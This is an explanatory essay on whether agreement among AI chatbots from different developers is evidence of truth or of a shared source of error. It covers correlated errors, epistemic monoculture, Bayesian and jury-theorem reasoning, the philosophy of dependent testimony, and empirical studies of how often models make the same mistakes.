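# When AI systems agree: evidence of truth or a shared source of error?

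## What would it mean for AI systems to converge?

AI systems converge when systems from different developers become more alike. They may become more alike in the answers they give, the mistakes they make, the way they represent information internally, or the values and style of their replies. People ordinarily treat agreement among separate sources as a reason to believe something, but whether they should do so with AI systems depends on how the systems came to agree.

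Suppose a person who wants to wash a car asks three chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. In early 2026, all three would probably have said to walk. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be at the car wash. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts that a user of the social network Mastodon posted the question after trying it on four AI products, and it became a popular test. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, run by Opper, a company that routes requests to many models, 42 of the 53 chose "walk" on a single try, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) prints replies from Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek that both recommend walking. One explains that driving such a short distance is inefficient, and the other gives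 difficulty walking as a reason to drive.

Someone who did not know the right answer could read three matching replies in two ways. The replies might have been reached independently and so corroborate one another, or they might repeat a single source, as three newspapers do when they print the same agency report. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research body Gradient Institute, describes reviewers that repeat a single source as "the same agent wearing different labels". The agency's report may still be true, but the second and third newspapers give the reader no further reason to believe it.

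Whether agreement is evidence of truth or of shared error depends on whether the sources are independent, meaning that once you know the truth, knowing one source's answer doesn't help you predict another's. You can't tell from the answers alone whether they are. You can spot the mistake in the car-wash case with a moment's thought, but people mostly ask chatbots about things they can't settle that way. Some commercial products nevertheless treat agreement as evidence of truth. The information company Thomson Reuters describes Model Council, a product from the AI search firm Perplexity that sends each query to Claude, GPT and Gemini at once and has a fourth model combine the results. It treats convergence among the three as a sign of confidence.

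### Four kinds of convergence

Writers on the subject use "convergence" for several different things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

The simplest kind of convergence is agreement, where two or more systems give the same answer to the same question. The shared answer may be correct, as when most chatbots name Paris as the capital of France. Systems can also agree when a question has no single correct answer. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models to name a tree in one word, and 95% of the answers were "oak". When the request was simply to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

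A shared error is narrower. It occurs when two or more systems give the same wrong answer to a question. The car-wash question is an example, and one experiment suggests that the models that get it wrong are misled by the same detail, the distance. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) examined seven open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, so that the experimenters could measure exactly how strongly each one favored "walk" over "drive". Six favored walking under all six phrasings of the question, while the seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favored driving under all of them. When the experimenters hid, neutralized or contradicted the distance, every model moved toward driving. Changing the stated goal, which ought to decide the answer, had smaller effects and no consistent direction.

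Systems can also get the same question wrong without giving the same answer. Suppose a user asks two chatbots when a small-town bridge opened, and one replies 1911 and the other 1923, when the true date is 1904. Perhaps the same records were missing from both chatbots' training data. If this happens often, their error correlation is high, meaning that they are wrong on the same questions more often than they would be if their errors were independent. The user is better off here than in the car wash example, because the differing dates show that at least one is wrong.

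Similar internal representations are harder to see from outside. A language model converts words into long lists of numbers, and the pattern of those numbers is its representation of the text. Two models have similar representations if, roughly, the same items are close together in both. For example, both might place oak near elm, and hammer far from either. Models with similar representations can still give different answers. If a developer copied a model and briefly trained the copy to decline medical questions, the two would be nearly identical inside but behave quite differently when asked one. Systems can also give the same answer without working alike. A pocket calculator and a language model both give 56 for seven times eight, though their workings have almost nothing in common.

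Finally, models may resemble one another in values, meaning what they rank as better or worse when they have to choose, or in style, meaning tone, length and layout. Two models could agree on how many hens a farm keeps and how much space each hen has, and still disagree on whether the farm should close. Models can also differ in style while giving similar answers. In a pilot for the census, Parikh used a measure of text similarity to compare free-form replies, and ernie-4.5 looked like the clearest outlier. The difference turned out to be in its wordiness and formatting. When limited to a single word, it gave more conventional answers than most of the other models, and none that was unique to it.

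The common complaint that all chatbots sound the same is therefore weak evidence that they hold the same things to be true. Kayser-Bril (2025) tried to quantify this similarity in *Are all LLMs the same?* ("LLM" stands for large language model) and concluded that measuring meaning is close to impossible. This difficulty is one reason the car-wash question and the one-word census are useful despite being trivial, since anyone can check whether two one-word answers match.

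### How developers make a language model

The way a company builds such a model helps explain how products from rival companies could share a single source.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer gathers a very large body of text, much of it from the public web, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure compares this prediction with the actual next token, adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, because all of these help to predict text. It also learns popular errors, because a model that predicts a myth scores well on text where most writers repeat it. *The Homogenizing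 Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes the models as mirroring patterns in their training data.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in several steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of good replies. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of replies, and the developer adjusts the model toward the kind the judges prefer. Developers also set tasks with checkable results, such as programs that must pass a test, and reinforce whatever leads to success. This last method could make agreement between models better evidence of truth, because models trained on whether their code works learn from the world as well as from what people have written about it.

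In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is often larger. The student acquires much of the teacher's skill at lower cost, but it may also acquire the teacher's mistakes. Something similar can happen unintentionally, because people post chatbot output on the web and developers later collect web text for pretraining.

Two companies that exchange no code may thus still share many ingredients. Both draw on the same encyclopedias, forums and scientific papers. Both are likely to use published training methods and the transformer, the standard design for language models since the late 2010s. The people who write and judge their example replies may have similar ideas of a good answer, and either company may have trained on text that the other's model produced. For these reasons, Gradient Institute argues that systems notionally built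 on different models can still share blind spots and failure patterns. However, each company also has its own licensed or private data, rules for filtering text, and written standards for how the assistant should behave. Companies seldom publish these details in full, so an outsider can rarely trace a given answer to a common ingredient. Which ingredients make models most alike is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between factual mistakes and harmless habits like "oak".

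### Epistemic monoculture

Similarity among models matters socially when people rely on those models. An epistemic monoculture is a state in which many people or institutions form beliefs through the same source, or through sources that fail together. The definition covers both how much the models resemble each other and how much people depend on them, and these two levels are easy to confuse.

Convergence among AI models and convergence among the people who use them can occur separately. Suppose a country had ten nearly identical chatbots, but its citizens checked every important answer against a library, a laboratory or a neighbor with first-hand knowledge. The models would have converged without the citizens' beliefs doing so. If the ten chatbots had nothing in common but only one was used, the population would still get its beliefs from a single source. The serious case is when both kinds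 of convergence occur together. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) places the concern here, where different model families (each made up of one developer's related models) produce similar outputs and are used on a massive scale.

"Monoculture" has a slightly different sense in the study of science. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) uses a distinction from Messeri and Crockett's 2024 work on AI in research between two kinds of monoculture, neither of which requires anyone to believe anything false. In a monoculture of knowers, all members of a community approach science from the same standpoint. In a monoculture of knowing, they all use the same kinds of method, for instance because AI tools favor quantitative work that transfers easily between problems.

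Epistemic diversity, the opposite of monoculture, is the range of claims, explanations and methods available or held in a population. A source can reduce this diversity even if it is always right. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* gives the example of a system that answers correctly but always offers the same explanation or line of reasoning where several valid ones exist. A student who sees only one proof of a theorem may be at a loss when a problem calls for another approach. Monoculture therefore carries two separate risks, unnoticed errors and a narrower range of ideas even when those ideas are correct, and a remedy for one may not reduce the other.

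Usage figures partly show how far people now depend on a few AI systems. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced on October 28 that its Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. The two figures should not be added together, because one is weekly and the other monthly, and many people use both products. In the United States, ChatGPT received an estimated 50% of all prompts sent to seven leading assistants in June 2026 and Gemini 30%, compared with 70% and 17% in January. Rijo takes these estimates from the audience-measurement firm Comscore, which published no margins of error. U.S. use was therefore heavily concentrated in two companies' products, but less concentrated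 in ChatGPT than it had been in January.

Counts of app users leave out people who use a model without choosing it. Other companies build Google's models into their own software, so someone who consults two services with different names may be using the same model. Rijo reports that traffic through Google's interfaces for its models had more than quadrupled in a year, to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. People who use a single app may also have little choice. Since October 9, 2026, free Gemini accounts have had access to only one model, Flash-Lite.

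### The comparison with a single crop

The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where it means growing a single crop over a wide area. This is efficient because one kind of seed, one machine and one timetable serve every field. But plants with the same genes have the same weaknesses. In 1970 a fungus spread through the US maize crop, where most of the hybrid seed carried the same inherited susceptibility. Planting more fields of the same maize would not have protected the crop. Similarly, adding copies of one model, or other models with the same flaw, does not catch an error that all of them make.

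The comparison with crops makes the problem seem easier to detect than it is, because a farmer can see a blighted field, while a false belief that every source supports looks exactly like a true one. It also makes the problem seem harder to fix than it is. Farmers must wait for new seed and another season, but a developer that discovers a flaw can correct it within days for everyone who uses the model.

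A more important difference is that genetic uniformity leaves a crop exposed whatever its cause, whereas models may give the same answer because it is correct, and that kind of agreement is desirable. A high rate of agreement is therefore not enough to show that a monoculture exists. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes this point formally. Whether models agree too much depends on how often we assume independent models would agree anyway, and on which models and questions the researcher includes. Two models that get nearly every question right will agree on nearly every question, even if they have no common source. A group of good models will look like a monoculture on school arithmetic, but the same group may look quite varied on questions near the limit of their ability.

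## When does agreement count as evidence of truth?

When two models give the same answer, the extra trust it deserves depends on how much more likely they were to agree on it if it is right than if it is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, uses this comparison to calculate how much their agreement should change the probability that the answer is right.

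### Two chatbots and a yes/no question

Suppose a cat owner asks two chatbots, A and B, whether a houseplant is poisonous to cats. Half the plants that owners ask about are poisonous, so before either chatbot answers, there is a 50% chance that this one is. Each chatbot correctly identifies 80% of the poisonous plants and 80% of the harmless ones.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds, the odds before the new evidence, by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false. When A answers "harmless", the ratio is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. The odds that the plant is harmless rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%.

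B then answers "harmless" too. Since only two answers are possible, A and B are either both right or both wrong, and the owner's confidence should be:

P(both right) / [P(both right) + P(both wrong)]

The owner therefore needs to know how often the two chatbots are wrong together. Write p1 and p2 for their error rates and r for their error correlation, which is 0 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. Then:

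P(both wrong) = p1 p2 + r √(p1(1−p1) p2(1−p2))

The product p1 p2 is how often A and B would both be wrong if their errors were independent, and the rest of the formula adds the joint errors that come from correlation. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* (Jaksland, 2022) uses the equivalent formula for how often two voters are both right. Here both error rates are 0.2, so the product is 0.04 and the square root is 0.16. P(both right) is 1 minus both error rates plus P(both wrong), which is added back because subtracting both error rates removes the joint errors twice.

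| Error correlation | P(both wrong) | P(both right) | Confidence in the shared answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 + 0 × 0.16 = 0.04 | 1 − 0.4 + 0.04 = 0.64 | 0.64 / 0.68 = 94% |
| 0.6 | 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.136 | 1 − 0.4 + 0.136 = 0.736 | 0.736 / 0.872 = 84% |
| 1 | 0.04 + 1 × 0.16 = 0.20 | 1 − 0.4 + 0.20 = 0.80 | 0.80 / 1.00 = 80% |

B's agreement adds 14 percentage points if the errors are independent, about 4 if their correlation is 0.6, and nothing if they are identical.

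Asking B helps the owner tell which answers to rely on and which to check. It does not make the owner right more often overall, because when two equally accurate chatbots disagree, the owner has no reason to prefer either. Correlation between the chatbots makes B a less reliable check. When A is wrong, an independent B gives the right answer 80% of the time, which alerts the owner to a problem. At a correlation of 0.6, B does this only 32% of the time.

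Correlation matters even more when the claim is unlikely to begin with. If only one plant in ten were harmless, independent agreement on "harmless" would raise the probability to 64%, so the owner should lean toward believing it. At a correlation of 0.6, the same agreement would raise it to only 38%.

### Questions with many possible answers

Now suppose the owner sends a photograph and asks for the plant's name. There are 101 possible names, all equally likely at the start, and a chatbot that errs is equally likely to give any of the 100 wrong ones. Two independent chatbots are still both wrong 4% of the time, but they give the same wrong name in only 1 in 100 of those cases, or 0.04% of the time. Both are right 64% of the time, so the owner's confidence in a shared answer should be 0.64 / 0.6404, or 99.94%.

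Agreement remains strong evidence here even if A and B always fail on the same plants. Both are wrong 20% of the time, but if each picks its wrong name at random, they give the same wrong name in only 0.2% of all cases. The probability that a shared answer is correct is therefore 0.80 / 0.802, or 99.75%. A high error correlation does little to weaken this evidence if the wrong answers differ, as they did when two chatbots gave different dates for the opening of a bridge.

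This gain disappears if all the errors give the same wrong answer. Suppose the plant resembles a more common one, and every chatbot that misidentifies it gives the common plant's name. Any two wrong answers then match, even though a hundred wrong names are possible, and the owner's confidence drops back to the yes/no figures of 94%, 84% and 80%. If half the errors name the common plant and the rest are spread evenly over the other wrong names, two wrong answers match about a quarter of the time. Confidence is then 98% for independent chatbots and between 95% and 96% at a correlation of 0.6.

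The strength of agreement as evidence therefore depends on how many wrong answers the models are likely to give, not on how many answers are possible. The models in Parikh's census could have named many trees, but nearly all of them chose "oak".

### Larger panels

The classic argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the French mathematician Condorcet. It applies to a group voting between two options, exactly one of which is correct. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) states two conditions: every voter must have the same probability of being right, which must be more than one half, and voters must be right or wrong independently of one another. If both conditions hold, a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties) is more likely to reach the correct decision, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 80%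 of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time in a group of three, 94% in a group of five, and almost 99% in a group of eleven.

Relaxing the conditions can change the result a good deal. If each new voter's accuracy is much closer to 50% than the last one's, a larger group can do worse than a smaller one, even though every member is right more than half the time. Jaksland cites a more encouraging result by List and Goodin for questions with more than two options, where voters may be right less than half the time. If each has a 40% chance of choosing the right option and a 30% chance of choosing each of two wrong ones, the most popular option is still more likely to be right than any single voter's choice.

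Condorcet's theorem gives the probability that a majority will be right before anyone counts the votes. Jaksland also points out that someone who already has the count should instead ask how likely the majority is to be right given that particular split. In an example from the philosopher Thomas Kelly, 50 people who are each right 60% of the time split 30 to 20. Opposing votes cancel, leaving ten votes that each multiply the odds by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. The resulting odds that the majority is right are about 58 to 1, a probability of about 98%. Jaksland treats this as an upper limit at best, because real voters are seldom independent.

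A simple formula shows how much correlation costs. Averaging n independent votes reduces their variance, the usual measure of random scatter, to 1/n of a single vote's. If every pair of votes has correlation r, the variance falls only to (1 + (n−1)r) / n of a single vote's. The effective number of votes, meaning how many independent votes would carry the same information, is therefore:

n / (1 + (n−1)r)

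As n grows, the number of independent votes the chatbots are worth approaches a ceiling of 1/r, where r is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.6, two chatbots are worth 1.25 votes, ten are worth about 1.6, and the ceiling is 1.67. At a correlation of 0.1, ten are worth 5.3 and the ceiling is 10. Reducing the correlation can therefore help far more than adding chatbots. The value of r for actual language models has to be measured.

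The formula only approximates how much a shared answer should be trusted. A single chatbot gives odds of 4 to 1, so 1.25 votes should give 4 to the power 1.25, or about 5.7 to 1, but the exact figure in the cat owner's case is 5.4 to 1. For larger groups, the average correlation between pairs isn't enough to determine how often the majority is right, because groups with the same average can have different patterns of error. Jaksland uses a minimum for the majority's accuracy that Ladha derived in 1992 and that holds for every pattern. For a very large group whose members are right 80% of the time, it guarantees that the majority will be right more often than the average member if the average correlation is below about 0.14. At higher correlations the majority may still do better, but this is not guaranteed.

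### Why competence and independence conflict

Voters can be correlated without influencing one another. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, trace this to common causes. Jurors who never speak to each other still see the same witnesses and sit in the same courtroom. If sunny weather makes jurors think better of a defendant, then one juror's vote for innocence is evidence that the weather is sunny, and so that the next juror will vote the same way. This is true even for someone who already knows whether the defendant is guilty, so the votes lack the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires.

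The natural fix is to hold constant both the truth and every common cause. For chatbots, this means considering one question, in one wording, with one body of training text. The remaining variation is specific to each chatbot, such as randomness in how it picks words, so it is reasonable to assume the answers are independent as long as neither influences the other.

However, this repair undermines the competence condition. A juror may be right in most trials, but if an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on the security video, nearly every attentive juror will be wrong. Similarly, a chatbot that is right about most plants will usually be wrong about a plant that most of its training text misdescribes. The chatbots are competent across all questions, but their answers are not independent. Considering a single question may make the answers independent, but the chatbots may not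 be competent on that question. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that no choice of what to hold fixed makes both of Condorcet's conditions plausible at once.

They replace his theorem with a weaker one. It assumes that some questions are easy, so that each voter is right with a probability above one half, and the others are hard, so that each voter is wrong with that same probability. As the group grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the share of easy questions. For example, suppose 90% of plant questions are easy, with each chatbot right on 87.5% of them, and 10% are hard, with each chatbot right on only 12.5%. A single chatbot is then right 80% of the time. A very large panel is right 90% of the time, because it gets almost every easy question right and almost every hard one wrong.

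Under these assumptions, larger groups are still more reliable if most questions are easy, and less reliable if most are hard. Dietrich and Spiekermann give a reason to expect mostly easy questions, which is that a voter who noticed being wrong more often than right could reverse every answer. That works only if someone finds out which answers were wrong. Their argument also doesn't show how the share of easy questions varies by subject, so models have to be tested on each kind of task to learn how strongly their agreement counts as evidence.

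### The dispute over whether numbers count

Philosophers came to the same problem by asking how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and whether the number on each side should matter. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are as reliable as the guru, but hearing from a hundred of them gives the layperson no more reason to believe a claim than hearing from the guru alone.

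Goldman derives this from Bayes' rule. Once the layperson knows what the guru believes, a follower's opinion adds support for a claim only if the follower is more likely to share the guru's belief when it is true than when it is false. Goldman calls a follower who fails this test a "non-discriminating reflector". Even a follower who copies the guru's opinion only 80% of the time, or 40%, adds nothing if that rate is the same for true and false beliefs.

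The same test applies to two chatbots trained on the same text. If the text includes a gardening page that calls the plant harmless, and both chatbots would repeat the page whether or not it was correct, then the second chatbot's agreement adds no evidence, just as a second follower of the guru adds none. But few pairs of chatbots are likely to be so uncritical on every question. At a correlation of 0.6, B agrees with 92% of A's right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so B's agreement adds some evidence that A is right.

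Goldman's test also shows that agreement can be stronger evidence in one pair of models than in another, even when the correlation between their errors is similar. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* describes a student who rolls a die before each exam question, copies a classmate's answer on one to five, and writes the opposite on a six. Suppose a developer trains a small chatbot to repeat a random five-sixths of A's answers and reverse the rest. If A is right 80% of the time, the small chatbot is right 70% of the time, and the correlation between their errors is 0.58. That is almost the same correlation as in the earlier example, where agreement raised the owner's confidence to 84%. Here confidence stays at 80%, because the small chatbot is as likely to repeat A's answer when it is wrong as when it is right.

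The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we may ignore factors we know nothing about, which would let a layperson treat experts as independent and count their opinions until a connection between them is found. Goldman disagreed, arguing that people who work in the same field are very often influenced by some third expert. The case for assuming independence is even weaker for chatbots, because their developers are known to draw on much of the same public text.

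In *When experts disagree* (2006), David Coady objects to Goldman's argument. He agrees that judging a view by how many people hold it is often a bad idea, but denies that dependent opinions are worthless in general. He holds that Goldman's examples are unconvincing and that his formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption, and he thinks this affects how we should treat rumors. The objection is worth taking seriously partly because real followers usually choose whom to follow. If a hundred people who could have gone to any doctor in town all trust the same one, their choice is some evidence that the doctor is good, even if none of them can judge a diagnosis.

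Developers make similar choices when they filter training text. If two companies each assessed the gardening page and kept it, their chatbots' agreement reflects two judgments that the page was worth keeping. That gives the owner a little more reason to trust the page, unless both companies relied on the same published filter, which would count as only one judgment. Coady's point makes it harder to dismiss a dependent opinion as worthless, but it doesn't show that such an opinion counts as much as an independent one.

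Rival camps in this field agree on few points, but one is the importance of independence. *Disagreement* (Feldman and Warfield, 2010) describes Adam Elga as defending the view that people should give ground on most matters when an equally capable person disagrees, and Thomas Kelly as holding that the original evidence can justify standing firm. Yet Elga holds that another opinion should move us only as far as we consider it independent of those we have already taken into account. In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) also argues that his view needs an exception for disputes about disagreement itself, but he makes no such exception for independence, which he regards as completely uncontroversial.

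Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011), writes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". He uses an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that people of his generation who studied at Oxford accepted a distinction between truths of meaning and truths about the world, while those who studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen did not think this could be a coincidence. Kelly's point is that if students believe something because their teacher does, their belief is not further evidence on top of the teacher's. The students may still be reliable, since a student who adopts a better philosopher's view may be right more often than one who works alone.

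Two chatbots trained on the same text are much like two students of one teacher. Each may be more reliable than a model trained on a smaller, more unusual collection, and the owner may do well to consult either. But after consulting A, the owner should discount B's agreement to the extent that it comes from the shared text. Elga's principle is a matter of degree, which fits the calculation, where partial correlation reduced the value of B's agreement without removing it.

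Jennifer Lackey challenged this consensus in 2013, arguing that nobody had defined a kind of dependence that makes an extra opinion worthless. As Barnett recounts the argument, people rely on another person's opinion either critically or blindly. A critical follower has checked the claim, or at least the source's reliability, and so contributes something. A blind follower contributes nothing, but only because believing blindly is irrational, and such a person was never an equal of the one copied. Neither case requires a special principle about dependence.

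Lackey also argued that opinions which depend only partly on a shared source can each add support. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate this with two experts who both base a belief on the same new book. Since each uses their own expertise to assess the book, a layperson who hears from both has more reason to believe the claim than one who hears from only one of them. Similarly, two chatbots may both have learned from the gardening page, but if developers also trained them to reason about chemistry, either might have rejected the page because the plant contains a known toxin. Their agreement is then weak evidence that the page passed two checks, unless the second chatbot is the first under another brand name and so adds no second check.

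Barnett's 2019 reply accepts much of this but keeps the principle. Lackey's treatment of the blind follower depends on defining equals as people who reason equally well. If equals are instead people equally likely to be right, a blind follower is the equal of the person they copy, and only dependence can explain why the follower's agreement adds no evidence. Barnett also describes a case in which nobody copies and everyone is rational. Millions of people judge the sex of chickens by the birds' strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. They all judge a certain bird to be male. Their verdict deserves 90% confidence, the same as a single person's, even if they learned the method separately and have never met.

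An observer could have predicted that these people would agree. On Barnett's account, one opinion depends completely on another if, before hearing either, it would be rational to be certain that they will match. He uses the usual test for complete independence, which is that one opinion doesn't help to predict the other once the truth is known, and applies it separately to true claims and false ones. Agreement is weaker evidence if anything makes it more predictable than accuracy alone would. Barnett gives the example of a teacher who explains some topics well and others badly, so that students who never copy still fail the same questions. Shared training text can affect two chatbots in the same way.

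This account also explains when checking helps. Suppose B starts from A's answer, always keeps it if it is right, and catches half of A's mistakes. B then agrees with all of A's right answers and half of its wrong ones, so B's agreement doubles the odds that the answer is right from 4:1 to 8:1, a probability of about 89%. If the owner knows that B never changes an answer, B's agreement adds no evidence, and confidence should stay at 80%.

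Agreement can be strong evidence even when we expected it, so "agreement counts for less the more we expected it" is a useful but potentially misleading summary of Barnett's view. Two independent chatbots that are each right 99% of the time will agree on 98% of yes/no questions, yet their agreement raises the odds that the answer is right from 99 to 1 to about 9,800 to 1. The owner should discount agreement only when it was likely even if the answer was false. Barnett therefore defines independence separately for the case where the answer is true and the case where it is false.

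Dependence can even make agreement stronger evidence. When two people have complementary skills and rarely make mistakes in the same area, their agreement tells us more than agreement between two equally accurate people whose errors are independent. Two chatbots that are each right 80% of the time could have an error correlation as low as −0.25, in which case they would never both be wrong on the same question. If they agreed on a yes/no question, their answer would then be certain to be correct.

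### Good reasoning from the same evidence

A correlation also leaves its cause unclear. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, consider a patient who receives the same diagnosis from two doctors. The doctors may have read the same test results, spoken to each other, or had similar training. Each could produce the same correlation between their diagnoses, but a faulty test, for example, would have had different effects in each case. Pilditch and colleagues report that people tend to overlook how much shared evidence reduces the value of a second report, and seem to judge the effect of shared backgrounds more accurately. They also argue that the usual Bayesian methods, which work well for a few sources, cannot yet represent a wider network in which the sources also talk to one another. Chatbots learning from each other's published answers on the web look a lot like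 such a network, so the calculations for two chatbots are best treated as a guide to the direction and rough size of the effect.

Dependence seldom makes agreement worthless. If two chatbots are equally accurate, and right more often than wrong, then at any correlation below 1 the second is more likely to repeat the first's right answers than its wrong ones, so its agreement adds some evidence, though perhaps very little. Agreement adds nothing only if the second chatbot makes exactly the same mistakes as the first or, like the student with the die, differs from it in ways unrelated to the truth. Even asking one model the same question twice can be informative. Pilditch and colleagues describe a result about measuring devices whose reliability is uncertain. Getting the same reading twice from such a device is some evidence that its readings are not just noise, and in certain cases a repeated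 reading supports a hypothesis more than a matching reading from a different device. But repeating a reading does not remove an error built into the device.

The hardest case for the owner is when both chatbots reason well. Franz Dietrich and Christian List, whose 2004 model Jaksland describes, pointed out that jurors have no direct access to the truth, only to evidence that may be misleading. So no jury, however large, can be right more often than an ideal interpreter of the same evidence.

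Suppose the available text about a plant points to the right answer 90% of the time, and A and B differ only in chance slips when interpreting it. If each interprets the text correctly 80% of the time, each is right about the plant 74% of the time, and agreement raises the owner's confidence to 85%. If each interprets it correctly 95% of the time, each is right 86% of the time, and agreement raises confidence to just under 90%. If neither ever misreads the text, each is right 90% of the time and agreement adds nothing. As the chatbots reason better, their answers deserve more trust, but a second answer adds less, because agreement can rule out only slips in interpretation. To get above 90%, the owner needs evidence from outside that text, such as a laboratory test of the leaves or the case records of a vet who has treated cats that ate the plant.

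## How often do different models make the same mistakes?

Different models make the same mistakes considerably more often than they would if their errors were unrelated. An early paper, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024), found that wrong answers to multiple-choice questions were systematically correlated across models, and used the correlations to sort the models into related groups. Later studies measured the size of the effect, but their results are easy to misread because they count different things. Some count how often two models' wrong answers match. Others count how often two models are wrong on the same question, whatever they answer, or how often every model in a group is wrong at once.

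### When two models are both wrong

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and their own hiring task. HELM, Stanford University's leaderboard, provided 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option exam questions. A leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, provided 349 models' answers to 12,032 harder questions, most with ten options.

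For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On HELM, the answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if models chose at random among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, they matched 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM matched more often than chance.

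The match rates also show that the models tend to give few different wrong answers, which limits how strongly their agreement supports an answer. Two models would have a match rate of 60% if they chose at random among about 1.7 wrong options (1/0.6) instead of three. On Hugging Face, the equivalent is about 2.4 wrong options, although most questions offer nine.

The chance figure is correct only if all wrong options are equally tempting, which is rarely true of an exam. Question writers try to include wrong answers that look right, so two students who had never met would probably also match more than 33% of the time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth and may attract the more accurate models. The 60% figure therefore shows that models make similar mistakes, but not that the models have a common source.

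Kim and colleagues then looked for features that made some pairs match more often than others. On Hugging Face, the match rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and 7.6 points higher for models with the same underlying design. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. There, the predicted match rate for two models from different companies was 60% if both had average accuracy and about 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy added about 5 points.

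Two models sometimes match so closely that they hardly count as separate sources. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

In the hiring task, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated some of the same pairs by hand. When one model rated an applicant higher than the researchers did, others tended to do so too. For two models from different companies, the correlation between these differences averaged about 0.65. Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. When each firm used a different model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of the 20% were no doubt unsuited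 to the job, so not all of these rejections were mistakes. But the result shows that a rejected applicant gains little by applying to a firm that uses another model.

### Correcting for accuracy

Kim and colleagues allowed for accuracy by ignoring correct answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, kept all the answers and subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

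similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is for two independent models with the same accuracies as the real ones. If their accuracies are a1 and a2 and each question has k options, it is:

a1 a2 + (1−a1)(1−a2) / (k−1)

Two independent models agree on a question when both are right, or when both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong option. If each is right on 80% of four-option questions, their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 65.3%. Similarity compares their actual agreement with this figure, on a scale where 0 means that they agree as often as independent models would and 1 means that they always agree. If they actually agree on 75% of questions, their similarity is 0.097 / 0.347, or 0.28. Two models that are each right 95% of the time have an expected agreement of 90.3%, so they would have to agree on 93% of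 questions to reach the same similarity.

The full measure also uses the probability each model gives each option. If one model narrowly prefers option A and another narrowly prefers option B, their top answers differ but their probabilities are nearly the same. Goel and colleagues therefore calculate how often two models would agree if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities.

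They applied this to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, using two sets of difficult questions. They divided the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same band, so that different versions of one company's model could not inflate the result. More accurate models were more similar to each other, even after the correction. The trend was stronger among models that had been post-trained to follow instructions.

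Kim and colleagues reached the same conclusion about accuracy, but the two studies are not independent, because both relied heavily on the same leaderboard. The trend may arise because better models work in increasingly similar ways. It could also arise because, as models improve, a larger share of the questions they still get wrong have either one very tempting wrong answer or an error in the answer key, so that correct answers are marked wrong.

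### What a panel of nine models is worth

The formula for the effective number of votes requires a measured error correlation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports one for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 pairs in the main test already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

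The average error correlation between two models was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. An average group of five was already equivalent to 1.96. At this correlation, adding more models would never bring the total above 2.6.

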